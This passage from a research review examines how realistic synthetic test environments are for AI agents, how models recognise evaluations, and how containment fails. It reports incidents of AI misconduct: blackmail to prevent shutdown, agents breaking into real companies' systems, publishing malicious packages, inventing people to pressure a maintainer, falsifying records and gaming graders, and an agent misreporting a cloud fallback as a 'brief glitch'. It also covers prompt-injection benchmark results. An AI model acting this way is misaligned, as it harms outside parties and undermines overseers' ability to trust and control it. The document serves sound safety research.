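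Litvak showed every email to 11 models under 10 system prompts, producing 220,000 judgements. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails when the prompt put security first and 97% when it put efficiency first. The model and the emails were the same each time, so the prompt caused the difference.

Litvak argues that real emails would not have allowed this kind of control because their links expire within hours, their quality varies, and nobody can balance them by category. This is only partly right, because an archive of real emails, shown to the same models under the same 10 prompts, would have isolated the effect of the prompt just as well. Invented emails do add control over the messages themselves.

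For example, a prompt that told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain made them worse at catching phishing emails in which the two did match. Litvak built 73 such emails, with domains that matched as they would if an attacker registered one and used it for both. Under that prompt, the models caught 43.1% of these emails and 84.6% of the other phishing emails. Under a minimal prompt that didn't mention domains, they caught 81.2% of the emails with matching domains and 54.9% of the others.

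The same control also meant that the sender's domain matched the link's domain in 98.4% of the legitimate emails. In real mail the two often differ, because colleagues share documents on Google's servers or send Zoom invitations. Litvak therefore wrote another 100 legitimate emails with links to other domains. With the domain-checking prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate emails in the main set and 72% in the new one. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures were 1.1% and 89%. The main experiment was a sound measure of the prompt's effect, but a company that relied on that experiment's false-alarm rates could have lost much of its ordinary mail.

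### What generated records leave out

Links to other companies' websites are easy to add once somebody notices they are missing. Generated records tend to lack several other features of real ones, and each missing feature can hide a failure.

A test mailbox may contain 40 messages where a real one contains 40,000, so a short test can't reveal failures that depend on a long history. Suppose Ana's manager told the assistant in January to hold all claims from a certain hotel. By March, the harness may have summarised the conversation and dropped the instruction, so the assistant pays the claims. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 benchmarks and found none that checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions in this way.

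**Contradictions.** Harrow Lane's travel policy might allow €150 a night for a hotel while a later email from the finance team says €180. A generator that works from one policy produces documents that agree with each other, so the test misses an assistant that follows whichever limit it reads first instead of asking which one applies. Zhao and Lin avoided this problem in their payment task by including a notice that lowered the standing limit.

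A newly generated company directory has no stale permissions. In a real company, Joel might move to the sales team and still be able to approve engineers' claims in the system a year later, although he no longer has the authority to do so. A test that uses the generated directory can't catch an assistant that accepts his approval just because the system allows it.

Language models tend to write typical examples, so few generated expense claims will involve rare cases such as a hotel refund in another currency or an employee who changed her surname between booking and travel. An assistant might record such a refund as a new expense and pay it out, but a test that doesn't include one would not reveal the error.

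Some problems appear only when linked records are compared. For example, two colleagues who share a hotel room might both submit the receipt. Each claim looks fine by itself, but the company would pay twice. A generator that creates each employee's claims independently is unlikely to produce such duplicates, so an assistant that never compares claims can still get a perfect score.

Researchers can add such cases by hand and list them in the answer key, but they will only add the ones they think of. A company can help by sharing the structure of its records, such as the age of each permission or the number of messages in each thread, without sharing their contents.

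### Comparing invented records with private ones

Litvak checked the realism of the legitimate emails by testing whether the 11 models accepted them. At least six models accepted 987 of the 1,000 under at least one of six prompts. This shows that the emails look plausible to language models, but not that they resemble real mail, since unrealistically tidy emails would pass more easily than real ones.

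A company that holds real records can run a better check without releasing them. The researcher sends the company the synthetic records and a program that measures features such as how often links lead to another domain, how long threads are and how many permissions are out of date. The company runs the program on both sets and returns only the totals. Very small counts could still identify someone, so the company should withhold them or add random noise.

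Even one aggregate figure can correct a misleading result. Suppose the company reports that 30% of its legitimate emails link to another domain. Litvak's figures for GPT-4o-mini suggest that the prompt would block about 72% of those and 4% of the rest, for an overall false-alarm rate of about 24%. This estimate assumes that the 100 extra emails are otherwise like the company's own, but it is much better than 3.8%.

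Synthetic records can match the real totals but combine details unrealistically. They might include the right number of large claims and the right number of new employees, but no large claims from new employees. To find such flaws, the company can train a *classifier*, a program that learns to tell real records from synthetic ones, and test it on equal numbers of each that it hasn't seen. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the researcher can look at which features it relies on to see what to fix. A score near 50% could mean that the synthetic records closely resemble the real ones or that the classifier is poor, so the company should first confirm that the classifier can detect a known flaw. The classifier has to stay inside the company because it may retain fragments of the real text.

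The most direct check is to run the agent on both the real and the synthetic records, inside the company and with no way to send anything out, and publish only how often it fails on each set. Some differences between the sets may not affect the agent, but even a small one, such as the domain of a link, may change most of its decisions. If the researcher used real records to train or prompt the generator, the company should also search the synthetic set for near-copies of them before anyone publishes it.

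### Five levels of realism in the services

*Environment fidelity* is how closely a test's tools, services and state match those of the deployment. It depends both on how realistic the records are and on the software that responds when the agent acts. Li and colleagues sort this software into five levels. The table shows what would happen at each level when the expense assistant creates a claim, and how many of the 40 benchmarks use that level.

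| Level | When the assistant creates a claim | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | Nothing happens, because a model only reads and judges a past run | 0 |
| Tools imitated by a language model | A second model writes a plausible reply | 1 |
| Mock services | Simple code written for the test stores the claim | 34 |
| Containers with real software | Real accounting software stores it on an isolated machine | 4 |
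| Live services | A real provider receives it | 1 |

Tests that use recorded logs can show whether a model recognises danger, but not how it would act. Li and colleagues therefore keep them separate from their set of 40 tests. In R-Judge, one of the log-based tests, GPT-4o correctly judged the safety of 74.4% of recorded runs.

Tools imitated by a language model are quick to set up. The ToolEmu benchmark uses GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools. A test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. But the model may accept a payment that real software would reject, or give a balance that contradicts an earlier one. Human reviewers agreed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real risks. OpenAI's tool simulator reduces imitation errors by using records of real tool calls.

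Mock services record what the agent has done and can enforce a permission table, but they produce only the errors their programmer included. The login pages in *CredLeakBench* and Ghifiardi's record service are both mock services. Containers run the real software, which adds its error messages, default settings and bugs. Live services add spam filters, usage limits and changes made by other people.

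These levels describe the software but give little information about the records in it. A container might run a real mail server with only three emails on it, while a mock service might hold ten years of linked accounts. A report on an experiment should describe both the software and the records.

### Invented people in real accounts

Researchers can also put fictional people on live services. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hold one person's private information and receive requests from another. They registered Gmail and Notion accounts only for the study. Before each scenario, they put an email with an invented person's health details in the agent's inbox and prepared a shared Notion page that an attacker would use to try to get those details. After each run, they deleted everything they had added.

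The agent used real services, including Gmail and Notion, so the experiment could show whether a defence works with them. The first defence asked a language model for advice on each disclosure, but the agent could ignore the advice. In the reported attack, 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked, and at least one item leaked in 48% of runs. Nothing leaked with the second defence, the researchers' own, which used code to intercept each tool call before it reached the service.

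This design is slow because Shim and colleagues had to fill and clean real accounts for every run, so they kept the live test small. They ran their main experiments on ten mock applications, testing each of 105 scenarios three times. The software in the live test is realistic, but newly registered accounts lack the years of messages and contacts that a real user would have.

Live accounts also weaken containment. If the agent mistypes an address, the message may reach a real person, and the provider may keep a copy of an email even after it is deleted from the account. Fictional data limits the damage, but researchers should also restrict the agent to addresses they control and check that the provider's terms allow the test.

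### Whether realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour

Li and colleagues conclude that reported rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher in more realistic benchmarks. If so, most published rates are too low, because only five of the 40 benchmarks use containers or live services.

The main example compares OpenAgentSafety with ToolEmu. In OpenAgentSafety, agents use real tools in containers, and ordinary requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks where something could go wrong. That range covers several models, while the 23.9% reported for ToolEmu is the rate for the safest agent tested. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, tools and scoring rules. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap. However, some of the failures counted in ToolEmu were not real risks, and correcting for them would lower its rate and widen the gap.

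Other results in the survey don't fit the pattern. Agent-SafetyBench uses mock services, yet its 16 agents behaved unsafely 69.6% of the time on average, well within OpenAgentSafety's range. In WASP, the only live benchmark, attackers partly redirected agents in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted. Real websites are harder to use than mock ones, so realism can also reduce the harm an agent manages to do.

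Li and colleagues also ran the same 12 models on four of the benchmarks, so differences between models do not affect comparisons between those benchmarks. Two of the four test resistance to prompt injection. On InjecAgent, which uses mock services, ten of the 12 models never obeyed the planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which the survey classes as containerised, the 12 models obeyed them in 40% to 100% of cases.

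This seemingly strong evidence for the finding depends on a doubtful classification. Zhao and Lin describe AgentDojo's mailbox and bank as objects in a Python program, which would make them mock services too. The two benchmarks also use different attacks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 0% on one and 100% on the other, a gap so extreme that the scoring needs checking. Li and colleagues reply that the 100% scores are genuine because the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's workplaces, but a scoring error that affected every workplace would produce the same agreement.

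The models' safety rankings on the four benchmarks agreed no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of them and the safest on AgentDojo. The benchmarks differ in the risks they test, how they score those risks, and how realistic they are, so the choice of benchmark can change which model looks safest even if realism has no effect.

There are still good reasons to expect realism to have some effect. Real software gives an agent more ways to cause damage and more unexpected errors to react to. In OpenAgentSafety, agents had the highest rates of unsafe behavior, 59% to 75%, when they used a web browser. To measure the effect of realism, a researcher would have to keep everything else the same. The expense assistant could process the same 50 claims for the same invented staff, first with a mock finance system and then with real accounting software in a container, with the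 same scoring rules for both. If it made more improper payments in the second test, the difference would be due to the software.

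## Whether agents behave differently when a setting looks artificial

Suppose the expense assistant rejects a false invoice at Harrow Lane and writes in its reasoning, "this company looks invented, so this is probably a test". It might have rejected the invoice anyway, but if it would have paid the same invoice at a real company, the experiment understates the risk. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model can tell, or says it believes, that it is being tested. Invented staff and mock services give a model more reason to suspect a test.

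### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers can show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. This shows whether the model can recognize a test when asked. They can also search an agent's reasoning for unprompted remarks about testing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls these prompted and unprompted evaluation awareness.

Neither measure shows whether the agent acted differently, and only a difference in its actions directly biases a result. If the assistant recognises every test but handles claims as it would at a real company, its failure rate is still accurate. To detect a difference, researchers have to vary how artificial the setting seems, or interfere with the model's recognition of it, and then compare the agent's actions.

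### GPT-5.2 on tests and real conversations

Williams and colleagues collected three kinds of GPT-5.2 transcript: real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones in which the model wrote a new reply to a real user's message, and conventional tests. Another copy of GPT-5.2 classified each full transcript as real use or a test. Other copies monitored the original model's reasoning, one for explicit statements that the model was in a test of its *alignment* (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and another for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work.

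| Transcripts | Classified as a test when asked (%) | Mentioned an alignment test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51 | 0 | 16.91 |
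| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89 | 0 | 0.84 |

Scheming tests check whether a model covertly works against its instructions. Reward-hacking tests check whether it games the scoring instead of doing the task.

When asked, GPT-5.2 identified almost every conventional test and mislabelled about one real conversation in 20. It mentioned alignment testing unprompted far less often. Even the 26.80% rate for scheming comes mostly from one of its 15 tests, "Sabotage safety eval", where the rate was 43.68%. The combined rate for the other 14 was about 1.8%. Eight of those 14 produced no mentions, although the detector recognised nearly every transcript from them.

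The detector's reasoning was mainly based on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. It misjudged real conversations for similar reasons, and many of these involved users who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

These recognition rates may overstate how often an agent detects a test while it works. The detector read whole transcripts, whereas an agent has to act before the outcome is clear. The real conversations also came only from ChatGPT and included no file attachments or Codex sessions. Some of the tests were long coding tasks, which look different from ordinary chats even when the work is real. The coding format can't explain the whole gap, because the detector also identified 99.93% of AIME questions as tests, and those are not agent tasks. But the comparison doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 would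 mistake a real company's expense assistant for a test. AISI makes a closer comparison for agents, between its tests and its own staff's real Claude Code sessions.

### Blackmail in runs the model took to be real

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) provided early evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a setting as artificial. It put models in simulated companies with fictional employees. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its shutdown. It did so much more often when it believed the situation was real, according to The Decoder, and models in general misbehaved less when they suspected a test.

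This is a correlation, because Anthropic grouped the runs by the belief the model expressed in its reasoning rather than assigning that belief to some of them. Suspecting a test may have made the model less likely to blackmail. Another possible explanation is that the model examined the scenario more carefully in some runs, which could have led it both to notice how contrived the situation was and to reject blackmail.

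The study is now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has released several generations of models since Opus 4. Later researchers have tried to change whether models recognize that a setting is artificial.

### Changing recognition inside the model

*Steering* means adding or removing a chosen pattern in a model's activations while it generates text. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed a pattern related to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

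This was an intervention, so the altered activations caused the change in behaviour. It is less certain that they did so by weakening the model's recognition of the test. A pattern that responds to suspicious content could also help a model notice a fraudulent invoice at a real company. Suppressing it would then make the model less safe for a reason unrelated to testing.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found an overlap of this kind in the open-weight model QwQ-32B. They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning, and held each one at its average value from the rest of the reasoning. Across their main experiments, 12.6% to 51.8% of runs mentioned testing without this intervention, and at most 1.4% did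 with it. Interfering with randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs that contained no mention of a test. The loss of such mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned while mentions stayed low. A researcher who saw only the drop in refusals could have attributed all of it to a change in test recognition.

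The direction of the effect varies across other steering experiments. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a pattern that separates tests from real use. Contrary to the Sonnet result, harmful requests succeeded more often when they pushed the model towards "test" and less often towards "real use", with shifts of 7.5 percentage points. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a method that reduced harm in Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, whether it was used to raise or lower awareness.

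### Changing what the prompt or the reasoning says

A simpler intervention is to tell the model whether the situation is real. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it added that the situation was real.

If these models behaved well only for graders, telling them the situation was real should have increased compliance. Instead, calling the request hypothetical increased compliance in some models, by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B, although most models showed no significant change. An agent that thinks nothing real is at stake may take more risks, so a test that looks artificial could also overstate the danger. Agents have sometimes mistaken real systems for test ones, so this concern extends beyond the laboratory.

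The sentences in these prompts may have affected more than the models' beliefs about whether the situation was real. For example, "This is a real situation" also implies that somebody could get hurt. The requests were chat prompts, so the results don't show how an agent would use its tools.

Researchers have also edited models' reasoning directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two such experiments. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about testing, which changed how often models took covert actions. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The results may differ because of the models, the tasks or the behaviour measured.

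### Recognition that leaves no trace in the reasoning

If agents changed their behaviour only when they said they suspected a test, the resulting error could be no larger than the share of runs in which they said so. For an assistant that mentioned a test in 5% of runs, the measured rate of fraudulent payments would be at most five percentage points too low. Researchers could then ignore the problem wherever such mentions were rare.

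A model can behave differently in a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied coding models trained to use Python type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data it handles) more often in tests than in real use. They regenerated parts of the reasoning until their detector found no mention of testing. A model based on Nemotron still used type hints more often in tests, with a gap of 7.0%. The gap was 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

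These models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so the experiment shows that the behaviour is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. A LessWrong post on measuring non-verbalised evaluation awareness found that similar models put nearly all of their awareness into words by default, except when the prompt told them to answer immediately, without reasoning. Researchers who turn off reasoning to save time on a slow local machine may therefore lose their best sign that the model has recognised the test.

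Training can also make a model mention graders less often. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared a late training checkpoint of the o3 model with the released version. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the released model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about graders.

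### The argument that recognition need not matter

A model could know that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, as people often do, and some of the data support this. GPT-5.2 recognised every SWE-Bench transcript as a test when asked, but a model has little obvious reason to repair software differently because someone is checking.

The o3 checkpoints provide stronger support. During capability training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of those tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or increased. The 95.2% rate for falsified records came from a checkpoint that reasoned about graders or oversight in more than half of its runs, so recognising a test did not ensure good behaviour.

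However, recognising a test can change a model's behaviour without improving it, because the model may guess wrongly what the test rewards. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an average over all mentions of testing could hide large effects in opposite directions.

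How much a model reasons about being tested can depend on what it stands to lose as well as on how artificial the setting looks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a quiz in which the model learns that a high score will stop its deployment. During training, the model reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation. This increase did not occur in a second version, where a *low* score would stop deployment, even though both versions told the model that it was in an evaluation.

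The Sonnet steering and the edited reasoning of 2025 both changed behaviour, so researchers can't assume that recognition is harmless. The sceptics are right, though, that a recognition rate of 99% doesn't mean that 99% of the results are wrong. Researchers have to check the effect of recognition for each model and each kind of failure. For the expense assistant, a low rate of fraudulent payments deserves less trust if the assistant's reasoning often mentions a test, though the direction of any error is uncertain.

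### What gives an invented company away

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, lists synthetic data as a potentially obvious sign of a test. The experiment did not vary invented identities by themselves, and there seems to be no published study that does. The list below is therefore a set of reasonable suspicions about Harrow Lane:

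- its web address ends in .example
- every account dates from the same afternoon
- the mailbox holds 40 messages, all of them relevant to the task
- amounts are round numbers, and every password starts with the same prefix
- a password that nobody needs sits in an email where the agent is sure to look

Researchers can remove most of these signs. They can buy an ordinary domain, spread the accounts over several years and fill the mailbox with lunch plans and delivery notices. Invented passwords don't need a visible prefix, because researchers can trace a leaked one by checking it against a list stored outside the test. They also need to check file names, error messages and environment settings for signs that the setting is artificial. The warning that set off GPT-5.4's refusals in ClawsBench came from the mock service, not from the people or records in it.

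Visible monitoring may also lead a model to suspect a test. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a model raised the possibility of a test in 25% of sales scenarios with monitoring and 10% without it. In a coding scenario, the figures were 16% and 17%, so the effect depended on the task.

Whether a model suspects it is being tested may depend less on realistic details than on a believable task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested open-weight models on agentic misalignment scenarios and concluded that the plausibility of the task drove evaluation awareness, not the realism of the scenario. Adding details such as a better staff directory might therefore do little to reduce awareness when the task itself is implausible, as when an assistant's inbox contains both evidence of an affair and a plan to shut the assistant down. Awareness also disappeared when the researchers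 removed system-prompt instructions that encouraged the model to reflect on its own thinking.

AISI points out that some of this suspicion may be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the setting looks.

Starting from real work avoids many of these cues, as the replayed conversations show. For coding agents, the hard part is imitating the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no records or services to consult. With all the resources described earlier, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test did not measure whether the added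 realism changed the agent's behaviour.

Researchers could measure whether an artificial-looking setting changes a model's behaviour by running the same 50 claims in two versions of Harrow Lane, one obviously artificial and one disguised. They would record whether the model recognises each version as artificial when asked, whether it mentions a test and which claims it pays. The artificial details should not bear on the decision to pay. If a supplier's invoice came from an .example address, the model might reject it simply because the address looked fraudulent. Putting the address in an unrelated lunch invitation would avoid this problem.

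### Whether small local models notice as often

Small models seem worse at telling tests from real use when asked. Nayan and colleagues gave 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, a set of 500 chat transcripts from tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, below the human score of 0.819. Training to follow instructions made more difference than size, raising scores by 0.05 to 0.17.

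Much of this apparent skill came from sensitivity to format. In a second set of prompts, some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test requests looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508. An expense assistant running on a small model might therefore label a real claim as a test because it arrived on a neat form.

Researchers disagree about how the internal signal changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how well activations separate tests from real use in 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the signal grew steadily with size. But it excluded Qwen models because their patterns looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language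 Models* (2026) included Qwen 2.5 and found no steady growth in that family or in Gemma 2, and larger models sometimes had a weaker signal.

Small models rarely mention being tested unless prompted, but size doesn't clearly explain why. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. A separate model detected some sign of awareness in 5.4% of outputs from Qwen3-8B and 5.3% from Qwen3-32B. The largest model tested, with 49 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 0.17%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) also found nearly equal peak rates for two Qwen 3.5 models, 5.6% at 9 billion parameters and 5.5% at 27 billion. Across the 15 models in that study, mentions were less common when a cue arrived through a tool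 (0.9%) than in the user's message (2.7%).

Some frontier models mention tests at higher rates. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong review, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. These figures can't be compared with the Qwen ones because the prompts and the rules for counting a mention were different. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from zero to 43.68% across the scheming tests, so the choice of test can easily affect the rate more than the choice of model does.

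No published study seems to give small local agents and current frontier agents the same tasks in the same synthetic company and compare whether they recognise the setting as artificial, whether they mention it, and how they behave. The effect of 4-bit quantization on recognition is also unknown. If a small model barely notices that the setting is artificial, a test at Harrow Lane could measure that model's behaviour with little distortion. A frontier model might recognise the same company as artificial at once, so researchers would need to repeat all three measurements on the frontier model before applying the small model's result to it.

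## How the boundary fails during an experiment

Running a model locally does not limit what its tools can reach, so an experiment that looks local and synthetic can still affect outsiders through a connection the researcher overlooked.

### Routes out of a local set-up

An agent may reach the internet through the tools a researcher gives it, such as a browser or a shell that can download software. These routes are the easiest to spot because the researcher chose the tools. Other routes come with the software around the model, and the researcher may not know about them.

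Some harnesses have a *cloud fallback*, which sends a prompt to a hosted model when the local one fails. Many programs send *telemetry*, or reports on use and errors, to their makers, and an error report may include the text that caused the error. Logs can leave the machine if the researcher keeps them in a folder that syncs to an online account. If two runs that should be separate share a cache, which stores files for reuse, one agent may find notes that another left there. A shared store of software packages may fetch a missing package from the internet for a container that has no connection of its own.

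Chung and Badhe argue that local processing is not a sufficient privacy boundary, partly because fallback and telemetry can move data across it and a software update can change where the data goes. For each such route, they would have an auditor record the destination, the kind of data, what the user is told and how long the recipient claims to keep the data. The auditor may mark a route as absent only with evidence. If the documents don't show whether the route exists, it stays "undetermined".

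Chung and Badhe applied this method to four systems, including Android's local model service and Microsoft Recall, which stores searchable snapshots of a user's screen. On a scale from 0 to 3, all four scored 1 for limiting access to data. The scores are based on public documents, without any tests, so they reflect how little those documents establish and don't measure how much data leaked.

### A fallback without a warning

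Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured one fallback directly in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*. Their home-automation system used agents on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel computer to control lights, switches and sensors. During ten minutes of ordinary operation, the Intel computer carried out 280 device operations and sent nothing to outside addresses.

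The researchers then sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its model could take in. The model returned an error, and the harness passed the work to Anthropic's API. Lookups of that API's internet address rose from 0 to 10. The user received no notice, the messages between the agents looked normal, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". Zhan and colleagues discovered the change by capturing network traffic.

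Zhan and colleagues describe the phone's model as local, but their equipment list identifies it as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hosted model, and the other two agents also use hosted models. Prompts may therefore have been leaving the house before the fallback, and the zero for ordinary operation covers only traffic from the devices. The experiment shows that data can go to an unexpected company without warning, but it doesn't clearly show a local system turning into a cloud one. It also covers only one forced failure, and its count of address lookups doesn't measure how much sensor data left the house.

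A silent fallback would also spoil a safety result. If the expense assistant's local model exceeded its context window while reading a long claim, and a hosted model took over and detected the fraud, the researcher would wrongly attribute the detection to the local model. The error would be systematic, because the hosted model would take over on exactly the claims the local model could not handle.

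### Internet access that the prompts denied

In 2026, several AI developers reported a larger failure in test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills before release. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent attacks a fictional target to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's prompts to its Claude models described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected.

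Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target. It found a real company whose web domain matched the target's name, broke into that company's systems and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's infrastructure.
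- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The name collision happened despite a review by Irregular's engineers. According to the company's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they believed nobody owned the name, but the real domain was not widely known and the review missed it. They had also given the agents the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the agents stayed inside the simulation. A reserved domain name would have prevented the collision but would not have closed the connection.

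Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts, which the company found in August. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others of similar severity.

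Other developers had used the same environments. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name, again after the testers had told it that it had no internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta as another such developer. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it has not published a total, as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes. Irregular also traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one.

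### Internet access that the testers intended

AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran 122 tests of seven models on two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it gave no explicit rules for using the internet.

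In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The runs were not independent, because one run could go wrong as a result of an earlier one. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had made public. A standard confidence interval around the 21% would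 therefore be too narrow.

In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, as Anthropic summarises it, the models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached Hugging Face's live systems. The other two failures were of a different kind, because the agents used a connection that someone had left open at Irregular and one that the testers had provided at AISI.

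None of these failures depended on where the model ran. A local model with the same skills, tools and connection could have reached the same systems.

### What a false statement does to the results

Researchers can observe whether an agent follows the rules of a simulation when it has been told truthfully that it is in one, and how it treats live systems when it knows it is working on them. The Irregular runs measured neither, because the testers had told the agents that they were cut off from the internet, but real companies' computers were responding to them.

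The same could happen at Harrow Lane. Suppose the researcher tells the expense assistant that all payments are simulated, but a configuration error connects the finance tool to a real bank. If the assistant pays a doubtful invoice, someone loses money. The researcher doesn't know whether the assistant trusted what it was told, and so had little reason to expect harm, or noticed that the bank was real and paid anyway. A refusal wouldn't show that the assistant is careful either, because the bank's unexpected replies may have confused it.

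Anthropic's models responded to the contradiction in different ways. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. The research model decided that it had reached a replica of the whole internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. Counting all three as "unauthorised access" would combine the first two models' mistake about the setting with Opus 4.7's mistake about permission. As the previous section explained, an agent may behave differently when it suspects a test, and here the testers had led the models to suspect one while the models' actions had real consequences.

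The errors also made the tests a worse measure of hacking skill. A run against the wrong company doesn't produce a valid score for the intended target. Irregular adds that the real domain lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could easily exploit it, and success against it is weak evidence of any one model's skill.

AISI found another error in some of its own runs, where a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Failure in these runs doesn't show a lack of skill, and an agent that went outside that scope may have been reacting partly to a task that looked impossible. However, some agents went outside it even when they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't explain every case.

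### Whether the runs show real-world behaviour

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. On this view, the runs are weak evidence of how Claude would act if it knew the systems were real.

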